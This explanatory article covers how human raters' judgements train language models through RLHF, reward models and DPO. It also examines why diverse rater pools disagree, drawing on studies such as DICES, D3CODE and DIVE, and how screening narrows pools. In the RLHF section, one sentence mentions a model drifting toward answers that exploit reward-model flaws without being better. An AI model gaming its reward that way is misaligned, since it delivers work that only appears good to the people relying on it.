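# Representative human feedback for AI training: diverse raters and consistent labels

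## How human judgements become training data

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of what a language model writes. Developers collect these judgements in large numbers and use them to change how the model answers. They need them because the first stage of training teaches a model only to predict the next word of text from a large part of the internet. A model can do this very well and still invent facts, write abuse or ignore the question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and its training method became the standard one.

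A rater is a person who makes a judgement about an item (many papers use "annotator" or "labeler"). A label is the recorded judgement, which may be one rater's choice or a combination of several. The rater pool is everyone whose judgements went into a given dataset. Ground truth is the label that a developer treats as correct when training or scoring a model, though it may be wrong. A gold label comes from experts or the developer, and the developer uses it as ground truth or to check other raters' work.

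### One item, from prompt to model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

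The label consists only of that choice. The rater may have known that Zuma had left office in 2018, liked the advice to check, or just liked getting a full sentence. The dataset's record of the comparison would be the same in each case.

Developers also ask people to write good answers, usually before asking them to choose between two. Ouyang and colleagues first trained their model to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. But good answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, it is hard to say what the single right answer would be. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

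The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. A common way to build one is to take an existing language model, remove its last layer and put in a layer that outputs a single number, a score for how good an answer is to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2)

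The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2. On the right, r1 and r2 are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if answer 1 scores one point higher, and to about 88% if it scores two points higher.

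If an untrained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 0.5 (r1) and the Zuma answer at 1.5 (r2), the formula gives only a 27% chance to the choice the rater made. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices across the whole dataset more probable, which here means raising r1 relative to r2. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. Ouyang and colleagues collected judgements on about 33,000 prompts for this step. They had raters rank several answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons.

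In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards the kinds of answer that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step and no human labels. Because the reward model replaces the raters here, a preference learned from them, such as one for a closing suggestion to check recent sources, can spread to answers that no rater saw. Developers also penalise the language model for changing too much from its original version. Without that penalty, it may drift towards answers that score highly by exploiting the reward model's flaws without being any better. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

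A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. For each answer in a pair, training measures how much more likely the language model now makes that answer than a frozen copy of its starting version does. The difference between the two measurements, suitably scaled, replaces r1 − r2 in the formula. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run, but it adds no information, so if the comparisons favour one group's taste, the training signal does too. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this limit in RLHF, writing that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

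### What a developer gains when labels agree

Developers have good reason to want raters to agree, because agreement makes much of the ordinary work of building a model easier.

The usual way to tell careful raters from careless ones is to mix items with gold labels in with the ordinary ones and check how often each rater matches them. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly by a screening test. Such a test needs an answer key, and therefore items that competent people label the same way. When competent people disagree about an item, a low score may mean that the rater clicked at random, or that the rater thought hard and disagreed with whoever wrote the key.

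Agreement among raters also saves money, because the developer needs fewer labels per item to find the majority view. Suppose 95 in 100 raters would pick the same answer. One label then matches the majority view 95% of the time, and a second adds little. If raters would instead split 60 to 40, one label matches the majority view only 60% of the time. A majority vote of five independent raters raises that to 68%, and a vote of 25 raises it to only about 85%.

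Developers also set written rules for their models. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that each rule in its public rulebook for model behaviour should be clear enough that a reader can take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. An answer that sets out the plan complies, while one that insists on going through the ethical concerns first is a violation. If two readers could not agree on which answer complied, OpenAI could not say whether a model had broken the rule or build a test for it. It published a set of such tests alongside the account in March 2026.

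Comparing models also depends on consistent judgements. Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model they had started from, 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. Such a result can help a developer decide what to release, provided that raters apply the same standard to each model. If one panel judges the old model and a panel with different tastes judges the new one, nobody can tell whether a difference in ratings comes from the models or the panels. The researchers also tested raters who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The study left open how the model would perform on inputs where people disagree about what it should do.

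### Sums and grief

How much a disagreement between raters should worry a developer depends on the item. If a model is asked for 17 times 24, the correct answer is 408, and a rater who marks 418 as correct has made a mistake that anyone can confirm with a calculator. If ten raters give two different labels to an answer like this, some of them are wrong, and the developer loses nothing by discarding the wrong labels. The developer may not need raters at all, since a program can check the answer.

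A user might write that their father died a month ago and that they still cannot face going to work. One answer suggests seeing a grief counsellor and talking to the employer about leave. Another suggests staying close to family, keeping up the customs of mourning and letting the work wait. Two attentive raters might choose differently, and no calculation can settle which answer is better. Some answers would still be bad, such as one that mocks the user or misstates the law on bereavement leave. But choosing among the rest depends on what the rater thinks grief is like and what a stranger ought to say about it.

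Most prompts fall between the arithmetic question and the one about grief. For the question about South Africa, raters can check the name, but whether the answer should advise checking a recent source is a matter of taste. OpenAI similarly says that a model's intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective criteria for success, such as mathematics, but that intelligence alone is not enough to decide which trade-offs to make between values.

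The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score and has no term for who the rater was, so it can't distinguish rater error from real disagreement. If 70 of 100 raters prefer one answer about grief and 30 prefer the other, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.85, whether the 30 were tired or came from somewhere with different mourning customs. In its plain form, the method treats a consistent difference of opinion as noise around a single scale of quality, though developers can change how they combine such labels.

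### What people still judge in 2026

In the InstructGPT recipe, all the reward came from a model of human choices. By 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two newer kinds of reinforcement learning alongside RLHF. In one, a program checks the answer, for example against a known solution, which suits mathematics and code. In the other, a language model scores the answer on each criterion in a rubric, and the scores are added up to give a single reward. The rubric method works for tasks that no program can mark, but its reward is only as good as the judging model.

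Comparisons are still used alongside rubrics. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes the two as the dominant forms of supervision wherever automatic checking fails, and calls RLHF and DPO standard tools.

AI models also do work that raters once did. To test whether Claude treats political views even-handedly, Anthropic (2026) gives it 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair ask for the same thing from opposite sides, and another Claude model grades the answers. Someone at the company still had to decide that even-handedness means answers of similar depth and quality.

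Written principles also depend on human judgement. In later training, Anthropic trains its models towards the values in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long statement of how it wants Claude to behave, and OpenAI trains towards its Model Spec. Such a document can replace many separate judgements, but people write it, and a person or a model still has to judge whether a particular answer follows it.

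Human raters still do some of the comparing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, states that workers from outside data platforms help to improve the company's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from the reinforcement learning stage, and adds that the company may train on chats that users flag with the thumbs and feedback buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data that experienced professionals helped to create, but not preference comparisons, so it is unclear whether that model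 learned from any. None of these documents gives amounts, and the share of the reward that comes from people is unknown.

The most visible change is the demand for professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains that a computer can check whether code runs, but no objective test exists for a good financial analysis or good advertising copy, so AI companies pay people to write the tests. The feature follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, whom the data company Mercor hired to write sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of what made the answers ideal. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, according to 凤凰网.

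In her next job, which was closer to traditional rating, Katya judged real conversations with a chatbot on points such as whether it had followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. No program can check whether a tone is right for them, and a rater's judgement of it depends on who the rater is.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that raters' judgements become the "human preferences" a model learns, but a project manager or the client who ordered the data often decides which values take priority. Where answers can't be checked, people still decide what counts as a good one, some by comparing answers and others by writing the rubric or principles that a machine then applies.

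Developers want raters to agree on labels because agreement makes raters easier to check and data cheaper, and lets developers test their labelling rules and compare models. They also have reason to want labels that represent the judgements of the people who will use the model, and those people often disagree. A wider pool of raters helps labels represent these users, but it usually reduces agreement somewhat.

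## Why a more diverse rater pool disagrees more

A more diverse rater pool lowers agreement when it includes people who would answer the same question differently. A short calculation shows how large the drop is and why it is sometimes too small to notice.

Pairwise agreement is the probability that two raters drawn at random give an item the same label. Suppose raters choose between two answers, and a share p of them prefers answer 1. Two raters agree if both pick answer 1, which has probability p², or if both pick answer 2, which has probability (1 − p)². So:

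agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement is 1 if everyone prefers the same answer and reaches its minimum, 0.5, if the pool splits evenly. It falls quickly as the pool becomes more divided. A 90–10 split gives 0.82, and a 60–40 split gives 0.52.

Unlike pairwise agreement, the share of items on which all raters agree tends to fall as more people rate each item. If 90% of people would choose a certain label, five raters will all choose it about 59% of the time, and 32 raters only about 3% of the time. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports unanimous labels on 0.5% to 36% of items, depending on the dataset, in four content moderation datasets. The lowest figure came from a dataset with about 32 raters per item, while the other three had five or six.

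### Two groups in one pool

Suppose the item is the pair of answers to the grieving user, and the target population contains two groups with different mourning customs. Group A is 70% of the population, and 90% of its members prefer answer 1. Group B is the other 30%, and 20% of its members do. Two randomly chosen raters agree 82% of the time if both are from group A, and 68% of the time if both are from group B.

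In a pool that matches the population, the share preferring answer 1 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Agreement is therefore 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.572, which is lower than in either group alone.

Agreement falls in the mixed pool because 42% of pairs have one rater from each group, not because any rater has become less careful. The raters in these pairs both pick answer 1 with probability 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2) and both pick answer 2 with probability 0.08 (0.1 × 0.8), so they agree only 26% of the time.

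The average of the two within-group figures, weighted by group size, is 0.778, so mixing the groups costs 0.206. That number is exactly twice the variance of p between the groups. To see why, rewrite the agreement formula as 1 − 2p + 2p². The pool's p is just the weighted average of the groups' values, so the 1 and the −2p come out the same whether one averages the groups or pools them. Only the squared term differs, and the average of the squares minus the square of the average is the definition of variance. So:

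agreement in the pool = average agreement within groups − 2 × variance of p between groups

Group A's share is 0.21 above the pool's share of 0.69, and group B's is 0.49 below it. The variance is 0.7 × 0.21² + 0.3 × 0.49² = 0.103, and twice that is 0.206. With more than two labels, agreement is the sum of the squared shares, and the loss is the sum of the between-group variances of those shares.

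For two groups, the loss is also 2 × (share of A) × (share of B) × (gap in p)². Because the gap is squared, a gap of 70 percentage points lowers agreement by 0.206 in this example, but a gap of 10 points between groups of the same sizes would lower it by only 0.004. Two groups can therefore differ enough for any large survey to detect, yet mixing them will hardly change the agreement figure. The loss for a whole dataset is the average over its items, so it is also small if the groups differ sharply on only a few of them.

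Under the formula, a mixed pool can't agree more than its groups do on average, but it can agree more than one of them. Suppose a group C replaces group B, also making up 30% of people, and 60% of its members prefer answer 1. Group C leans the same way as group A but is more split, with an internal agreement of 0.52. The representative pool has p = 0.81 and agreement of 0.692, so a developer who had been recruiting only from group C would get more consistent labels by switching to the representative pool.

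### Krippendorff's alpha

Most studies of rater agreement don't report the raw probability. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects it for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two labels on the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a rating scale, it can count a difference between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) note in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* that it also handles missing labels and any number of raters, which suits data where each person rates only some items.

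Alpha can be low even when raters are careful, for example when most items deserve the same label. If 90% of all labels in a dataset are "safe", two labels drawn at random will match 82% of the time. Raters who agree on 85% of pairs then get an alpha of 1 − 0.15/0.18 = 0.17. If the labels were split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", the same 85% would give an alpha of 0.70.

Alpha is also low if the items are all divisive. If thoughtful people split 60–40 in favour of answer 1 on each of a thousand prompts, two labels match 52% of the time, whether they are on the same prompt or on different ones. Alpha is then 0, the same as if people had tossed coins. With two possible answers and many raters, alpha is the variance between items in p, the share of raters choosing answer 1, divided by the largest variance possible given the overall share across items. Alpha is higher when items differ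 clearly in p, so researchers who pick controversial items should expect a low figure.

Labels with a low alpha can still be useful. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people give 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. Individual raters differed a lot (alpha was 0.29), but the averages of the roughly nine ratings on each comment put the comments in a broadly similar order to scores that an earlier project had collected for the same comments (the correlation was 0.67).

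Researchers can also compute a version of alpha that pairs each rater in a group only with raters outside it. If agreement within a group is higher than agreement with outsiders, its members share something that the others don't. Pandita and colleagues made this comparison for US political groups, using toxicity ratings of 5,000 social media comments. Democrats scored 0.283 with one another and 0.258 with everyone else. Republicans scored 0.185 with one another and 0.237 with everyone else, so they resemble group C in the example above. In these data, a Republican-only pool would have been both narrower and less consistent than the general pool.

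### DICES

The fullest test of a diverse pool on chatbot safety is DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) started with about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe reply. They drew two samples and gave each to a different pool of raters, who read conversations of at most five turns and judged the chatbot's last reply.

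The larger sample, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and was meant for comparing countries. Its 173 raters came from India (93) and the United States (80). Each rated only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings on 24 safety criteria.

The smaller dataset, DICES-350, was designed for comparing groups within one country. All 123 raters lived in the United States, and each rated all 350 conversations on 16 criteria. The researchers say such work usually uses three to five raters per conversation. They crossed three age groups (Gen Z, millennial, and Gen X or older) with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White) and aimed for equal numbers in each of the 12 combinations. This lets a researcher separate, say, the effect of being young from the effect of being Black, which is hard to do if most of the young raters are also Black.

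The team then removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work. Some had spent suspiciously little time on the task, and some had given every conversation the same label. Neither test penalises raters for disagreeing with the majority, so the clean-up shouldn't have removed honest dissent. The remaining 104 raters no longer had the demographic balance the team had planned. Nearly half (49) were Gen Z, and 13 described themselves as multiracial, a category outside the original design.

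The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question. Just over 60% of the 36,400 verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

Aroyo and colleagues concluded that raters in a diverse pool disagree much more often, and that this challenges the usual ideas of what makes a gold label and a good rater. But they give no figure for a narrower pool rating the same conversations, so DICES doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the diversity. The conversations were also adversarial, so they would probably have divided a narrow pool too.

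Their comparison of ethnic groups gave different results depending on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than the other groups did when agreement was measured by alpha. White raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least when it was measured by the share of raters choosing the most popular label, which does not correct for chance.

DICES-350 also has gold labels from trust and safety experts who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The gold label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. On 30% the gold label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe, and on 4% the reverse was true.

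Experts may recognise policy breaches that ordinary readers miss, which could explain some of that gap. Majority voting could also contribute. If 40% of raters find a conversation unsafe, a majority vote records it as safe, and the label doesn't show their objections, even if most of them came from one group. Whatever the cause, someone who sided with the crowd majority on every conversation would have matched the experts only 66% of the time, and might well have failed a screening test based on gold labels.

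### Twenty-one countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared countries on a much larger scale, with 4,309 raters in 21 countries and more than 500 in each of eight regions. Each person rated 40 online comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They also rated five plainly harmless comments as checks, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed even one. At least three people per region rated each of the 4,554 comments in the dataset.

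The table gives agreement within each region, and agreement between its raters and those of the other regions, in the same units as alpha.

| Region | Within the region | With other regions |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 |
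| Chinese cultural sphere | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In six of the eight regions, people agreed more with others from their own region than with people from elsewhere, and in several of those regions the difference was statistically significant. But all the agreement scores are low. The average is about 0.12 within regions and about 0.10 across them, so a developer who recruited in one region instead of all eight would raise average agreement by around 0.02.

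Part of this disagreement arises because D3CODE took half its comments from those that earlier raters had tended to split on, and alpha is low on such items by construction. The raters also all reported a high level of English, which probably made them more alike than the populations of their countries. D3CODE may therefore understate how much regions differ on ordinary material in their own languages.

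Davani and colleagues also grouped the same raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, regardless of where they lived. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, a wider spread than among the regions. They included both the most and the least cohesive groups in the study. Members of the least cohesive group endorsed few of the moral statements and agreed with outsiders (0.10) more than with each other (0.07).

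### Thirty groups and a thousand images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, ran a similar test on AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompt-image pairs. The 637 raters lived in the United States or Britain and fell into 30 groups of about equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. They scored how harmful each image was to them and, separately, how harmful other people would find it.

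Overall alpha was 0.24, again on items that the team had picked partly because trained safety raters had split on them. The differences between groups were real but mostly modest. With age, ethnicity and topic held fixed, a random woman's score was higher than a random man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. A Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's with a probability of 0.57, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups. For Gen Z compared with Gen X, the probability was 0.503, a difference that is statistically detectable in a dataset this large but has no practical importance.

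Differences of this size barely affect the agreement figures, as the squared gap in the formula would suggest. Agreement within the five ethnic groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.27, and agreement between each group and the rest ranged from 0.23 to 0.25. Some combinations of characteristics stood out more. Agreement was 0.33 among Black Gen Z raters and 0.24 between them and everyone else. Sorting raters by age alone would have missed this, because Gen Z raters as a whole agreed with one another no more than the full pool did.

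To fill its quotas on the recruitment platform, the team counted Middle Eastern raters as East Asian and Southeast Asian raters as South Asian. This grouping may partly explain why the East Asian group had the lowest internal agreement of the five.

Experts were much stricter than the crowd in DICES, but in DIVE, raters trained in safety policy passed many images that the diverse pool considered biased. One team summarised the crowd by majority vote and the other by the most common score, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they count against the idea that experts simply apply the crowd's standard more severely.

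### How much group membership explains

Knowing a rater's group is of limited use for predicting their ratings. Most of the disagreement in D3CODE and DIVE would remain if every rater came from a single region or ethnic group. Some of it reflects personal taste, and some comes from causes such as tiredness or unclear instructions.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) argues that earlier studies often made groups look more different than they are. Some people give everything high scores, and others give everything low scores. In Pei and Jurgens's data, each person rated about 50 comments. If the few Hispanic raters in a study happen to be lenient, Hispanic people as a group will look lenient, because the analysis treats one person's 50 scores as 50 independent pieces of evidence about the group.

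Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters on a five-point scale, and that Hispanic raters scored them about 0.30 points lower than White raters. Their analysis accounted for differences between comments, but not for whether each rater generally scored high or low. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the data with a separate baseline for each rater, none of the demographic differences remained as a general tendency. The same was true of a second dataset, on hate speech.

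They then split D3CODE's raters at random into two equal groups and analysed each separately. The only general trait that mattered in both groups was how strongly a rater valued protecting others from harm. Age, gender and country mattered mainly in combination with each other or with features of the comment. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both groups. In a fourth dataset, the strongest predictors were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought a site should remove it. These questions come close to asking for the rating again, which makes the result less informative.

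The method is deliberately conservative and pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so a demographic difference it didn't detect may still exist. But some attempts to predict individual labels support the same conclusion. Maurer and colleagues list *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) among the studies that found no convincing evidence that adding raters' demographics improves the predictions, though they also list studies that did find an improvement. The fallacy in the title is assuming that a group's average applies to each of its members.

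Evidence from outside offensive language is scarcer. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten raters for each. Each dilemma was a choice between an action that showed a certain trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, and one that didn't. In one, a manager whose team is panicking about layoffs wonders whether to admit to being just as scared, and nine of the ten raters advised hiding it.

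Groups hardly differed in how often they chose the action with the trait. Raters in England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men chose it 43% of the time and women 41%. The largest gap between sizeable groups was six points, as under-35s chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and people aged 45 to 54 chose it 41% of the time.

This is good evidence that the groups don't differ much in overall temperament, but weaker evidence that they agree on particular dilemmas, because opposite differences can cancel out in an average over hundreds of dilemmas. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another choose the empathetic action in one dilemma, and the shares are reversed in the next. Both groups then average 50%, but a rater from one group would agree with a rater from the other only 18% of the time. The agreement formula depends on the gap between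 the groups on each item, which these averages can't show. The 550 raters were mostly British or American, so the study provides little evidence about wider cultural differences.

### Items on which groups differ

Differences between groups of raters are concentrated on certain kinds of item, most clearly content about social groups. In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues took the majority verdict of raters in each of eight regions and measured how widely the verdicts spread. The average spread was 0.47 for comments that mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, 0.41 for comments chosen because they were likely to divide people, and 0.31 for comments chosen for their moral language.

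One of the most divisive comments complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural spheres didn't, so the split didn't follow a simple divide between the West and the rest of the world. But each region's result for a comment came from only about four people, and when a comment splits people evenly in every region, chance alone will produce a spread almost as wide as 0.47. The figures show that comments about social groups divide people, but they are weaker evidence that people divide by region.

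DIVE gives similar results for images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from the rest of the pool, then counted the images that the group would usually flag as unsafe and the others would pass. Of the 450 images that the team had classed as potentially biased, the South Asian, Latine and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that the other raters would pass. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. Age made no large difference on violent and sexually explicit images. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so a few of these cases are probably due to chance.

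These fractions are small, around 5% or 6% of the bias images, but the choice of raters decides the label on those images. Overall agreement was nearly the same across ethnic groups, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have no reason to suspect that a pool without South Asian raters was missing anything.

How much groups of raters disagree also depends on a comment's wording. In Pei and Jurgens's data, Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Their results on D3CODE suggest that women react more strongly than men to slurs about prostitution, which mostly target women. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower scores than younger ones, but the reverse was true among liberals, so comparing raters by age alone would tend to cancel out the differences.

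Groups also differ more when raters are asked how harmful an image is to them than when they are asked how harmful others would find it. Rastogi and colleagues found that the probability of a Black rater giving a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57 for the first question and 0.53 for the second. For women compared with men, it was 0.55 and 0.52. A developer who wants raters to agree could therefore ask about harm to others, but would learn less about how the groups themselves react.

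Maurer and colleagues suggest spending more of the labelling budget on comments that groups rate differently. Comments with slurs against women might need labels from many women of different backgrounds, while a few raters of any kind may be enough for comments that groups rate similarly.

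## Who supplies human feedback today, and why the pools are narrow

A developer who wants more labels from a particular group needs a rater pool with enough members of that group. The best-documented pools date from 2020 to 2023. They are old by AI standards, but companies now disclose less about the raters for current models.

### Four early pools

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used raters from Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, to train OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues hired raters through Upwork and Scale for InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used raters from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, to build a chatbot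 at Anthropic. OpenAssistant, an open project, relied on volunteers, who supplied about 461,000 quality ratings according to *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024).

| Pool | Known size | Location or nationality | Selection | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | 21 people in a survey | 45% American, 30% Filipino | Speed and agreement with researchers | 72% between raters |
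| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40, of whom 19 answered a survey | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | Screening test, including agreement with researchers | 73% between raters |
| Anthropic (2022) | 143 people in a survey | US-based Mechanical Turk workers, plus Upwork freelancers | Mainly the quality of their dialogues | 63% with researchers |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | About 13,000 | Volunteers, in several languages | Raters chose to join | – |

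The agreement figures are raw percentages, with no correction for chance.

The percentages in the survey of InstructGPT's raters imply that only 18 gave a nationality: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About 22 raters gave none, so Americans could have made up between 8% and 62% of the team. Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. This fits the survey only if Bangladesh is counted as part of Southeast Asia. Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

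Demographic surveys count each rater once, even though some raters supply far more of the labels that a reward model learns from. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of their workers had produced about 80% of the data. If those 20 shared the work equally, each supplied 4% of the comparisons, and the chance that two comparisons drawn at random came from the same one of them was 20 × 0.04² = 0.032, or about one in 31. By this measure, the pool was equivalent to at most about 31 equally active raters, however many people had signed up.

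The researchers drew up a list of "select" workers and kept them on throughout the project. Of the 28 select workers in the survey, none was over 54 and one was Black. Of the other 115 respondents, 18 were over 54 and ten were Black. Each rater chatted with the model and chose between two replies at every turn. The researchers only afterwards checked how often they agreed with the raters' choices, and the result was the 63% in the table.

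Anthropic's pool for provoking harmful answers was similar. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports 324 US-based workers, about 50 of whom produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The workers were about as likely as the general population to be White (79% against 76%) but twice as likely to have a degree (66% against 33%). *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google chatbot, also gives figures on its raters. It acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented and that the raters might not reflect the users.

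### What developers disclose about current raters

Anthropic says in its Claude 3 documentation, quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), that it works with "several data work platforms". These platforms hire and manage the raters. Anthropic makes similar statements in its 2025 documentation for Claude 4 and its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Google and OpenAI describe their human data just as generally in their 2026 training summaries.

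These statements don't include where raters live, how many there are or how often they agree, so an outsider couldn't use them to fill in a row of the table above for a 2026 model.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues criticised private companies for making decisions about feedback data "in an opaque manner", and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a shared dataset. They also wanted developers to keep feedback data separate from commercial data, so that user privacy would no longer be a reason to keep it secret.

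Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 workforce comes from journalists. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, at least 250 times the size of the InstructGPT team. That headcount doesn't show how many countries the contractors come from.

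### Screening for agreement with researchers

OpenAI's researchers had a practical reason to screen raters. In an earlier summarisation project, raters had liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the resulting model produced summaries that pleased the raters but that the researchers thought were fairly poor.

Stiennon and colleagues set out to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". New raters all worked on the same set of comparisons, and for some of them the researchers immediately showed which summary they had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They continued to measure agreement during the project and fired the lowest performers.

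Ouyang and colleagues used a similar test for InstructGPT. They labelled a set of texts for sensitive content and ranked a set of answers themselves, then looked for applicants who agreed with them about 75% of the time on each task. The cut-offs were soft, and the final choice of labellers was partly subjective.

Such a test removes careless people, but also careful people who see things differently from the researchers. Suppose 60% of the test items have a clear answer, and raters from groups A and B both match the researchers on 90% of those. On the other 40%, where custom or taste matters, group A matches the researchers 65% of the time and group B 40%. Overall, a group A rater agrees with the researchers on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 80% of items, and a group B rater on 70%.

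With 40 such items and a pass mark of 75%, about 84% of group A would pass, but only 31% of group B. If group B made up 30% of the applicants, it would make up 14% of the raters. With 100 items, its share would fall to 7%, because a longer test measures each person's agreement more precisely and group B's true agreement rate is below the pass mark.

These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect depends on how many test items are contested. But one of OpenAI's two tests covered sensitive speech, which includes the kind of content rater groups differ on most.

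It isn't clear that screening made the InstructGPT labels more consistent. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second set, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed 77.3%, perhaps because their comparisons were easier. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters with poorer agreement didn't improve their reward model, although everyone in that comparison had already passed the first screen.

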